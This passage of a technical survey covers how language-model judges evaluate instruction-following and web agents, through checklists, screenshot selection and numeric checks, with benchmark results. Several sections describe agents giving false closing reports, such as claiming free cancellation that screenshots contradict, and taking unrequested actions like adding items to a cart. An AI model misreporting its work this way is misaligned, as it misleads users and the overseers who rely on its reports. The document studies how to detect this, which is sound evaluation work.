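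ComplexBench also uses programs to answer some of the questions. A language model first extracts the part of the response that a question concerns. A rule then checks exact requirements such as length and keywords, while a language model answers the open-ended questions. The developers chose this split after language models did badly at counting and calculation in preliminary experiments.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, add priorities to the checklist. Their 1,000 Chinese instructions have primary requirements, which are essential to the user, and secondary ones. If a response meets every primary requirement, its score is

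0.5 + 0.5 × (share of secondary requirements met)

and it passes if the score is above 0.8. These labels can decide whether a violation matters. Suppose a checklist for the Lisbon booking marks the double room and the city as primary and the other six settled constraints as secondary. The booking meets four of those six, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/6, or about 0.83, and passes despite the price and the cancellation deadline. If either of these were primary, it would fail.

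A developer who controls the wording of the instruction can avoid the extraction step by listing the constraints in the prompt. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark whose prompts list up to 20 constraints. The table's counts for the older benchmarks, except CFBench, come from that paper.

| Benchmark | Instructions | Average constraints | Where the checklist comes from |
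|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 820 | 3.00 | Judge compares successive versions |
| InFoBench | 500 | 4.50 | Yes/no questions for each instruction |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 4.19 | Annotators write questions and mark structure |
| CFBench | 1,000 | 4.24 | Models draft, people revise |
| MOSAIC | 4,000 | 10.50 | The prompt already lists the constraints |

FollowBench's average of three requirements comes from its five levels, but a higher level does not always add a requirement. In its "Example" category, which has 200 instructions, each new level adds a distracting example to the prompt instead.

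These benchmarks' scores for response-writing models are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 met only about three constraints in a row as the levels rose. Models have changed a great deal since, and MOSAIC's longer lists reflect that. But meeting most constraints is still much easier than meeting all of them. In a more recent experiment in *IF-CRITIC*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training met 85% of the constraints in CFBench but met every constraint in only 59% of the instructions.

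GPT-4o judged those responses, so the percentages include its errors. *IF-CRITIC* also compared several newer judges with human labels on 150 CFBench instructions, using CFBench's own checklists. When the judges received the whole checklist in one call, Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.808 on violated constraints and GPT-4.1 had 0.637. If GPT-4o misses violations at a similar rate to GPT-4.1, the true share of fully correct responses could be well below 59%, although correct responses that GPT-4o wrongly rejected would raise it.

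### When a checklist improves the ranking

The best direct test of a checklist's value is still the IF-RewardBench comparison, in which Wen and colleagues had judges rank the same responses with and without one. With the checklist, GLM-4.6's average ranking correlation rose from 0.270 to 0.422, a larger gain than Gemini-3-Flash's, but results differed greatly between types of instruction.

| Judge | Single message, overall → checklist | Several turns, overall → checklist | System prompt, overall → checklist |
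|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 → 0.561 | 0.460 → 0.599 | 0.489 → 0.555 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 → 0.523 | 0.438 → 0.510 | 0.410 → 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 → 0.359 | 0.257 → 0.412 | 0.208 → 0.415 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 → 0.429 | 0.263 → 0.428 | 0.189 → 0.409 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.098 → 0.202 | 0.127 → 0.214 | −0.062 → 0.296 |

For instructions in a single message, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked responses slightly better without a checklist. All five judges did better with one when the instructions were spread over several turns or included a system prompt. This suggests that a checklist helps mainly by finding and collecting the constraints, which is easy when they are all in one short message. The Lisbon instruction is a single short message, so a strong judge might gain little from a checklist when ranking responses to it. A checklist would still help a developer see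 which constraint the judge got wrong.

A judge given a checklist still has to do the checking, even when people have corrected the list, as they had here. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's reasoning, the correlation it achieved using a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, not far above the 0.253 it reached without reasoning or a checklist. Qwen-3-32B kept most of the benefit of the checklist without reasoning, reaching 0.253 with a checklist and 0.106 without one.

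### A model trained to write checklists

*IF-CRITIC* trains one model to write a checklist of an instruction's constraints and another to judge responses against it. Both start from Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. The first learned from checklists that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote for the training instructions. In a manual check of 1,000 test samples, 99.29% of the constraints and 97.50% of the complete checklists were correct.

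The 99.29% covers only constraints that the generator wrote, so a dropped constraint can't lower it. The 97.50% is therefore more useful, and it means that about one checklist in 40 had a fault, which is low compared with the error rates of judges. However, the instructions in this test were requests for text, and a task on a live website may depend on details that its instruction doesn't state.

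The judging model, also called IF-CRITIC, returns an explanation and a yes or no for every constraint in one call. To make its training data, the developers had DeepSeek-R1 judge each response five times. Two other models checked the explanations, and the developers discarded the 11.3% of judgments that failed. For length limits, a program measured the relevant text and DeepSeek-R1 revised its judgment to match the measurement. The developers then took the majority answer for each constraint and dropped constraints on which fewer than 75% of the remaining judgments agreed.

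IF-CRITIC's F1, averaged over four test sets and over met and violated constraints, was 0.866, compared with 0.857 for Gemini-3-Pro in its better setting. On violated constraints, IF-CRITIC beat the best general-purpose judge on EvalCritic, 0.806 to 0.753, but trailed o4-mini on Multi-IF, 0.844 to 0.900. IF-CRITIC's own generator produced EvalCritic's checklists, which may have helped its score there. Multi-IF's labels come from verification code, so they depend less on annotators' interpretation.

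Removing the program that measured length lowered the average F1 from 0.861 to 0.827 on EvalCritic and from 0.895 to 0.825 on Multi-IF, the largest average drop from removing any of the four filtering steps. This is some evidence for using a program for exact checks, although here the program improved the training data and did not check the final answers.

### Faults in generated checklists

Checklists for web tasks can fail in other ways. While building Microsoft's Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues found faults in generated checklists. Some cause the judge to miss violations, while others make it too strict.

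A judge can miss a violation if it writes its checklist after seeing the agent's work. Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent's work would satisfy. Such a judge might look at the Lisbon confirmation page and write "the booking offers free cancellation until 6 March", which is true of the page but isn't what the user asked for. Writing the checklist from the task alone removed this problem.

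Even without seeing the work, a model can write a criterion that tests a related but different quantity, such as the number of remote job postings when the task asks how many people work remotely. When Rosset and colleagues let an AI research agent revise the verifier's prompts, it proposed a rule that each criterion must test the exact concept in the task, and this fixed some false acceptances. The criterion "Price under €450" has the same problem, because it lets the judge check the listed price instead of the total.

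Invented criteria usually make a judge too strict. One task asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old checklist also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify links. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

The effect can be harder to isolate. A task similar to the Lisbon one asked for the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a score of at least 8 out of 10, and then for the nearest coffee shop. The agent scored 2 of 8 on the old checklist, partly because that checklist also required the hotel's total price and street address. Removing those two criteria would have raised the score only to 2 of 4. The rest of the improvement, to 9 of 9 on the new checklist, came from rewriting the criteria for the search and the choice of hotel.

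Invented criteria can also hide violations if the work meets them easily. Rosset and colleagues count their process score, which rates how well the agent carried out the task, as a pass if it reaches 0.8. With equal points for each constraint, the Lisbon booking gets 6 of 8, or 0.75, and fails. If two trivial criteria are added, such as "opened a booking site" and "the confirmation names the hotel", it gets 8 of 10 and passes. The Universal Verifier guards against this by separately deciding whether the user's goal was achieved, but a system that uses only the average does not.

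Some criteria penalise one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find the member of *NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If one criterion checks the name and the next checks Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points twice. The Universal Verifier grades each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that point, so the second step can earn full credit. This measures the agent's work fairly, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so the overall verdict has to be failure.

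Conditional instructions need entries that apply only in some circumstances. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, a flat checklist contains two entries that one purchase can't satisfy. Rosset and colleagues mark such criteria as conditional and leave out those whose condition is not met. In a task about the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, the criterion for reporting the cost counts only if a direct flight exists on the given dates. However, a judge can then miss a violation by getting the condition wrong. If it accepts an agent's false claim that organic blueberries were sold out, it never checks the organic requirement.

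A checklist drawn from the instruction also can't list everything the agent should leave alone. One user asked an agent only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over the run to find actions the user didn't ask for. For the Lisbon booking, that pass could catch an added breakfast or insurance policy.

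Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gain in agreement between the Universal Verifier and people to better checklists, but call this estimate anecdotal. A separate experiment shows the checklist's effect on false acceptances more clearly. Different models judged runs first with checklists they had written themselves, then with checklists written by GPT-5.2.

| Judging model | Failed runs accepted, own checklist | Failed runs accepted, GPT-5.2's checklist |
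|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 6.8% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 3.4% |

GPT-5.2's checklists roughly halved false acceptances for o4-mini and GPT-5.4, but hardly helped GPT-4o, which still accepted a third of the failed runs. o4-mini did not simply become stricter, since it rejected 25% of successful runs both with and without the checklists. GPT-5.4 became somewhat stricter, with false rejections rising from 21% to 26%. The test set has only 140 runs, so most of these differences amount to a few runs.

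A model can also write a different checklist each time it gets the same prompt. This was the main reason Cohen's kappa between the Universal Verifier and people ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. A developer who compares two judges on a single run of each could mistake this variation for an improvement. Fixing the checklist for each task before the comparison removes this source of noise.

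### One call for the checklist or one per constraint

*IF-CRITIC* also compared, for eight general-purpose models, checking the whole checklist in one call with checking each constraint in a separate call. The scores are the average F1 over met and violated constraints in four test sets.

| Judge | One call per constraint | Whole checklist in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.857 | 0.855 |
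| o4-mini | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.668 | 0.641 |

The first four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of them did slightly better with the whole checklist, and Gemini-3-Pro did about equally well both ways. The other four did better with separate calls. *IF-CRITIC*'s explanation is that judging several constraints at once is harder, but a model that reasons at length can use the full list to understand how the constraints relate.

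GPT-4.1's loss of 2.3 points is much smaller than the nearly 12 points Pan and colleagues measured for the same model. The two studies used different metrics, and the way Pan and colleagues selected their test items probably inflated their figure. The *IF-CRITIC* test sets were not selected that way, so they are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Most of GPT-4.1's loss was on violated constraints. On CFBench, for example, its F1 fell from 0.689 to 0.637 on violated constraints but only from 0.919 to 0.918 on met ones.

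Separate calls take more compute because the judge processes the same material again for each constraint. If the instruction and the record of the Lisbon booking come to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), one call processes 20,000 tokens and nine calls process 180,000, unless the provider can reuse the shared part. In *IF-CRITIC*'s training experiments, each step took about three times as long with QwQ-32B as the judge as with IF-CRITIC. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of separate calls, because QwQ-32B is also more than twice the size of IF-CRITIC and reasons at greater length.

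When judging text, a developer with a strong reasoning model has little reason to pay for separate calls, but one with an older or non-reasoning model may catch more violations by making them. When judging agents, the number of constraints may not account for most of the cost. In a typical run with three criteria and 47 screenshots, the Universal Verifier made 65 calls, 47 of them to rate how relevant each screenshot was to the checklist.

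## Finding the evidence in a long trajectory

A judge with a correct checklist can still accept the wrong room if it misses the line that shows the fault. Suppose the agent's run on the Lisbon booking produced 50 screenshots. Screenshot 31, the room page, shows the €44 tax and the 6 March cancellation deadline. This time the confirmation page repeats only the hotel, the dates and the listed price of €418, and the agent ends with the message "Booked for €418 with free cancellation."

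The evidence for both faults is now in only one of the fifty screenshots. A judge can't find the faults if it receives only the last screenshot, and it may overlook them even if it receives all fifty, especially if it accepts the closing message as accurate.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording in which the instruction asked for a logo with a triangular accent, but a pentagon was inserted instead. The later recolouring and export matched the request exactly, so most of the recording looks like a success. The paper tests judges on 1,373 pairs, each consisting of an instruction and a recording of desktop work, and the median recording has 121 steps.

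### Attention dilution

Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of their input against each other. An attention head, one of many such units in a model, gives each item in the input a score *s*. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Suppose the tax line scores exactly 8 points more than each of the other items. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the tax line's weight among *n* items is about 2,981 / (2,981 + *n* − 1).

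| Items in the input | Weight on the tax line |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |

This is attention dilution. The relevant passage gets less weight as more text or images are added, even though its own score stays the same. To keep about 75% of the weight among 100,000 items, the tax line's lead in score would have to rise from 8 to about 12.6.

Similar passages can reduce the weight on the relevant evidence as much as a longer input can. If ten of the other 999 items score only 1 point below the tax line, the tax line's weight falls from 75% to about 20%, roughly the same drop as if the input were ten times longer. A booking run contains many similar items, because every search result has a price and many have a "free cancellation" badge.

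The example is simplified to a single head. Real models have many heads in many layers, and training can cause some of them to give a relevant passage a much larger lead. A later layer can also amplify information that received little weight earlier. The formula therefore explains how a long input could cause a judge to miss a violation, but it can't predict how often this happens.

### How accuracy changes with length

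Models from 2023 used a fact best when it was near the start or end of a long input and worst when it was in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Those models are several generations old, and judges differ widely in newer measurements.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on LongRewardBench, in which a judge reads a long text and picks the better of two responses. Kev-4B, a small model that decides without lengthy reasoning, was right 78.0% of the time on inputs of about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens and was 44.4% at 64,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length.

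The figure for 64,000 tokens comes from only nine items. Kev-4B got four of them right, and guessing would get four or five. The drop at 8,000 tokens is better evidence that long inputs hurt the small model. The task also differs from checking constraints, because a judge can often pick the better of two responses without finding every relevant line. GPT-5.6's steady score therefore doesn't prove that it would find one tax line among fifty screenshots.

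Some poor scores on long inputs come from limits on input length rather than problems with attention. Two other models in the same test, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored about 46% overall because they can't accept inputs above 32,000 tokens, and most of the longest items exceeded that. Of the items they did answer, d1-ultra got 73.8% right and Decision-1 got 70.4%.

Xue and colleagues measured how well three judges agreed with people as runs by OpenAI's web agent, Operator, grew longer. Agreement fell sharply for two of them, WebVoyager's judge and Autonomous Evaluation. WebVoyager's judge receives every screenshot, and Xue and colleagues attribute its decline to token overload. Autonomous Evaluation receives a list of actions that grows with the run but only the last screenshot, and they attribute its errors to the screenshots it doesn't receive. Longer runs may also come from harder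 tasks, which are harder to judge for other reasons.

Even for the WebVoyager judge, dilution is only one possible cause. According to Rosset and colleagues, the judge keeps only the last 30 screenshots by default when a run exceeds its limit. If it fails on an 80-screenshot run, the evidence may have been in the first 50, which it would not have received.

These studies show that some judges do worse on longer inputs. Attention dilution would cause this, but so would truncated input, similar-looking passages and harder tasks. None of the studies measured where a judge's attention went, so none links dilution directly to missed violations.

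### What judges receive

A developer can give a judge the last screenshot, all the screenshots, a selection of them, the log of actions, the agent's closing message, or a mix of these. Xue and colleagues compared several judges on human-labelled runs by six web agents. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels, averaged over the five agents for which all three judges have scores, and its agreement on Operator alone, whose runs often exceed 100 screenshots.

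| Judge and its input | GPT-4o, five agents | o4-mini, five agents | GPT-4o, Operator | o4-mini, Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation: last screenshot, actions | 78.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager: all screenshots, closing message | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge: selected screenshots, actions | 82.9% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

With GPT-4o, the judge given only the last screenshot agreed with people more often than the judge given all of them. On Operator's long runs, the judge given all the screenshots agreed more often, probably because the last page shows less of what happened in a long run. Selecting screenshots worked better than either approach.

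But WebVoyager's judge also receives the agent's closing message and doesn't receive its actions. Xue and colleagues found that false claims in those messages were a primary cause of the judge's low agreement, because they often led it to accept failed runs. So the result is weak evidence that extra screenshots lower agreement.

The agreement figures also need a baseline, because most of the runs failed. A program that always answered "failure" would agree with people on about 59% of the runs by these five agents. The judge from AgentTrek, a system for collecting training data, has scores for only three agents (SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use). With GPT-4o, it agreed with people on 66.9% of those agents' runs, while the program would agree on about 70%. The AgentTrek judge is the only one in the comparison that needs the agent's stated reasoning as input.

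AGENTREWARDBENCH, which has the same first author as AgentHorizon (Xing Han Lù), provides more evidence that this reasoning can mislead a judge. Its error analysis describes judges that accepted an agent's account of its own actions when the pages did not support it. The collection contains 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks by agents based on four models, and the experts who labelled the runs agreed 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judges tested on it exceeded 70% precision.

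AGENTREWARDBENCH also varied the input, giving judges screenshots, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the elements on a page), or both. Providing both did not raise precision, which shows that adding information doesn't always help. But the tree and the screenshots describe the same pages, so this test doesn't show what happens when the run gets longer.

The 70% ceiling is for all tasks combined, and precision varied widely between them. GPT-4o with accessibility trees had 69.8% precision overall, but 94.6% on WorkArena's office tasks and 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++. Many failures were also easy to recognise because the agent ran out of steps. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 such runs, and the experts had labelled 94% of them as failures. Only 283 of the 946 failed runs ended because the agent chose to stop, as it did in the Lisbon booking. A judge's false acceptance rate on those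 283 could be much higher than its rate on all failures.

### When the evidence is missing from the input

A judge cannot detect a violation when its input contains no evidence of it, but its score may make it look as if it did. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the final reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault.

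It could not have detected any of the faults, because its input was identical to the input for the correct run. It simply flagged correct runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends a measure that exposes this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The result was zero for all four types. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The support desk is scripted and each faulty run has one clean fault, so these near-perfect results are unlikely to carry over to fifty screenshots of live web pages.

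A judge that sees only the end of a conversation can catch some failures. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a judge on simulated retail support, where the contents of a database determine success. The judge read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs, accepting the other 39%, and also rejected 16 of 92 correct runs. It cost less than a cent per run. If an agent changed the wrong order twenty messages before the end, this judge might see no evidence of the error.

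A judge can also credit evidence that isn't there. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that answer questions about videos, removed one required piece of evidence from the record of a run and had the judge score the run again. The judge lowered its label for that piece in 73% of cases but not in the other 27%.

### WebJudge's three steps

WebJudge tries to keep the decisive screenshots without overloading the judge. Xue and colleagues describe three steps.

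1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, using only what the task states.
2. A model describes each screenshot separately and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those with a score of 3 or more.
3. A model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with the reasons for choosing them, and the full list of actions. It returns "success" or "failure".

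WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because Xue and colleagues found that such messages often contain false claims. In the Lisbon run, the judge would not receive the words "free cancellation" from the agent and would have to find the cancellation terms in a screenshot.

WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. With o4-mini, it rated 58.3% of Operator's runs as successful, against 61.3% for human reviewers. The gap is small partly because false acceptances and false rejections offset each other. Agreement of 83.7% implies that it wrongly accepted about 6.7% of all runs and wrongly rejected about 9.7%. That means it accepted about 17% of the failed runs. With GPT-4o, the figure is about 37%, so selecting screenshots doesn't make up for a weaker model.

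WebJudge can also be too strict. On AGENTREWARDBENCH, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0% but rejected many successful runs. It accepted 33.3% of the WebArena runs by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while experts accepted 55.1%.

The second step gives each screenshot one score for the whole task. The scoring model has the list of key points but doesn't record which ones each screenshot is relevant to. A room page that shows the cancellation deadline competes for inclusion with search pages that are relevant to several constraints. If the room page scores only 2, the final model never receives it.

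This step also accounts for most of the cost, since each screenshot needs its own call. A run with 47 screenshots needs 49 calls. Xue and colleagues trained a smaller model, WebJudge-7B, to rate the screenshots, which leaves only two calls to a larger model. Agreement with people averaged 87.0% over the six agents, compared with 85.7% when o4-mini handled every call. The training data included runs by three of those agents, but WebJudge-7B also did slightly better than the o4-mini version on the other three.

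### The Universal Verifier's evidence for each constraint

The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot against every constraint, which gives a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each constraint. Part of the table for the Lisbon run might look like this, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Screenshot | Free cancellation up to 5 days before | Total under €450 with taxes | Guest rating at least 8.5 |
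|---|---|---|---|
| 9: search results with prices and badges | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 31: room page with tax and deadline | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 46: payment form showing €418 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 50: confirmation showing €418 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots in each column, up to a fixed number such as five. If a constraint has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier drops earlier ones that score below 5. Here it drops screenshot 9 from the cancellation column, which removes a badge that could mislead the judge. When two screenshots tie, the verifier ranks the later one higher because it is more likely to show the current state. The room page needs to rank among the top screenshots in only one column to reach the next stage.

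A model then examines the selected screenshots and writes down what each one shows about its constraint, for example "free cancellation until 6 March" or "€418 plus €44 tax". The later steps use these notes, so the model that scores the constraints doesn't have to search fifty images. This method works less well for a constraint whose evidence builds up across many screenshots, such as a running total.

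The verifier also scores the checklist twice, once from the agent's actions and text alone and once with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that sees the screenshots may fill in support for the agent's baseless claims. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. If the agent's claim and a screenshot conflict, the screenshot takes precedence.

In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract of the paper, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues treat such contradictions as failures, along with claims that have no evidence behind them and cases where the agent didn't open all the pages it needed. They still allow an agent to infer something from absence, such as reporting that there is no way to book online if none of the pages it visited shows one.

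Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own annotators labelled one set, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled the other.

| Judge | 140 runs: failures accepted | 140 runs: successes rejected | 106 runs: failures accepted | 106 runs: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
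| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failed runs than the other two judges on both sets. On the first set, it rejects about as many successful runs as WebJudge, so it isn't simply stricter there. On the second set, it rejects more than twice as many successful runs as either of the other judges.

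The labels for the second set favour the Universal Verifier. Annotators first labelled each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their label. The table uses the final labels. Of the 34 labels they changed, 31 went from success to failure. These changes lower the Universal Verifier's false rejections and can raise the other judges' false acceptances. For example, a run that WebJudge accepted becomes a false acceptance if the annotators changed its label from success to failure.

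The Universal Verifier accepted 5% of the trajectories that annotators first labeled as failures and rejected 62% of those they first labeled as successes. Its low false acceptance rate therefore doesn't depend on the labels they later changed, but its false rejection rate does. The annotators may have changed labels because they deferred to a confident explanation, or because they noticed faults they had missed. One annotator described a task about UPS drop-off points in which the agent listed plausible services. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed those services.

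The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. On 593 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 90.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. The true success rate may lie between them, because the Universal Verifier wrongly rejects some successes. WebVoyager's judge looked reliable in its original validation, where it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks.

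Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's advantage to the way it scores screenshots. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that scoring, because the verifier also has a better checklist, two rounds of scoring and a newer model. Giving the other judges the same model closed part of the gap. A cleaner test would change only how screenshots are selected and count how often each method drops the decisive one.

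The method takes many model calls. If a run has *M* screenshots and the verifier selects *S* different ones for closer analysis, then

calls = *M* + *S* + at most 8

For the run with 47 screenshots and three constraints, the 65 calls were 47 + 10 + 8. A run with 121 screenshots, three constraints and up to five screenshots for each constraint would need at most 144 calls. The calls for individual screenshots can run at the same time, and a smaller model can do the first rating, so time and cost grow more slowly than the number of calls.

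### Letting the judge search the run

A developer can also give the judge tools and let it decide which screenshots to open. In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues compared this with giving the judge the whole recording, up to 300 screenshots, in a single request. They had people record pairs of closely related tasks, then swapped the instructions, so each failed item shows competent work on a slightly different request. The table covers six of the eight models they ran both ways on the 528 hardest items.

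| Model | Single request: failures accepted | Single request: successes rejected | Tools: failures accepted | Tools: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 43.6% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3% | 30.0% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.8% | 14.1% | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 6.2% | 34.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.1% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 22.9% |
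| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 37.0% | 68.1% | 38.3% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 accepted fewer failures and rejected fewer successes. Its balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, the best result in the test. The two Qwen models also accepted fewer failures, but they rejected so many more successes that their balanced accuracy fell. Gemma 4 31B accepted far more failures with tools than without them. Searching a run takes skill, and a model that opens the wrong screenshots may do worse than one that receives everything.

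Invalid answers count as errors here, so some of the differences may come from technical failures. The single request also combined screenshots four to an image for some models, including both Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 received them separately. Three other models often failed on the 528 items, so the error rates are higher than a developer should expect on ordinary runs. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%.

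People made these recordings, so they contain no agent reasoning or closing message that could mislead the judge. The strongest judges still accepted about one in ten of the hard failures. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step recording in which the person published changelog text nobody asked for.

Some evidence isn't in the recording. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, points out that files, database records and live web content aren't in the input a judge receives. The judge then has to read the file or query the database before it gives a verdict. For the Lisbon booking, a judge with access to the user's account could open the reservation and read the tax and the cancellation deadline, even if no screenshot showed them.

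## Checking prices, ratings and other numeric limits

Even if the judge finds screenshot 31, and so has both the €418 room price and the €44 tax, it still has to turn "a total under €450 including taxes" into a comparison of two numbers. The table splits that work into five steps and gives one error at each step that would make the judge miss that the €462 total is over the limit.

| Step | Correct result | An error that hides the €462 total |
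|---|---|---|
| Read the limit | €450 for the whole stay | Takes €450 as a limit per night |
| Choose the operator | Strictly less than | Takes "under €450" to mean "about €450" |
| Find the figures | Room €418, tax €44 | Takes only the €418 |
| Convert and add | €418 + €44 = €462 | Assumes the €418 already includes the tax |
| Compare | €462 is not under €450 | Accepts €462 as under €450 |

The judge made its error before it compared €418 with €450, when it picked a figure that left out the tax. A developer who reads only the comparison in the judge's explanation will agree with it, because 418 is less than 450.

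The difference between a strict and an inclusive limit matters only when a value equals the limit. "Under €450" rules out a total of exactly €450, while "at least 8.5" allows a rating of exactly 8.5. A judge that confused the two kinds of limit would still reject a total of €462.

A judge can also miss a violation when the price and the limit are in different currencies. If the site listed prices in pounds and a pound was worth €1.155, a total of £400 would be €462. A judge that ignored the currency sign would compare 400 with 450 and accept the booking.

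The judge's answer is "yes" whichever step fails, so a count of wrong verdicts doesn't tell a developer which step to fix.

### How often judges miss numeric limits

Agents often break numeric limits. Xue and colleagues sorted the failures of OpenAI's Operator by cause and found that 57.7% were errors with filters and sorting, compared with 19.6% for navigation errors. Operator often overlooked limits on numbers and times, or applied the wrong range. These are the agent's errors rather than a judge's, and some of the filters had nothing to do with numbers, but they suggest that violations of this kind will be common in the work that judges of web agents evaluate.

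Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting judges' errors, in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 runs by agents on Android phones and had two to four people label each one. They then looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged, since a fault in one method's prompt is unlikely to explain those errors.

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judging model, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were false acceptances. The judges missed a constraint in the task in 27 of the 78 runs, accepted incomplete work in another 27, and accepted a screen that merely looked right in 17. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were false rejections. A judge's tendency to overlook constraints therefore depends heavily on the underlying model.

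The 27 missed constraints could involve any specific requirement, so 27 is not a count of numeric errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that failed to pick the "nearest" parking lot. A missed price limit could also fall under the category of screens that looked right. The published evidence on price, rating or distance limits in particular seems to consist of single cases.

### Misreading digits

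A judge that works from screenshots has to read the numbers in an image. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The best models read clean text almost perfectly but did much worse on text altered in ways that people can still read. Most prices on a booking page are clean text, but a price half hidden behind a cookie banner may be closer to the altered kind.

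Models do far worse when a number appears as a position on a scale instead of as digits. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 models on pictures of measuring instruments such as dials and gauges. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real images correctly and 26.3% of the synthetic ones. Models got the value wrong more often than the unit. Instruments that combine several readings were the hardest, because the model had to read each part and then calculate the result.

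Newer models may read dials better, and reading a dial is different from reading a printed "€418". The result is more relevant to parts of a web page that show a number by position, such as a row of partly filled stars or a price slider. To check whether an agent set a range of $25 to $200, a judge may have to read the positions of the slider's handles, much like reading a gauge.

Small or blurred screenshots could also cause misreadings. Wang and colleagues designed a simple judge and varied the number and resolution of the screenshots it received. The table gives its accuracy over all 931 runs.

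| Screenshots | Resolution | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

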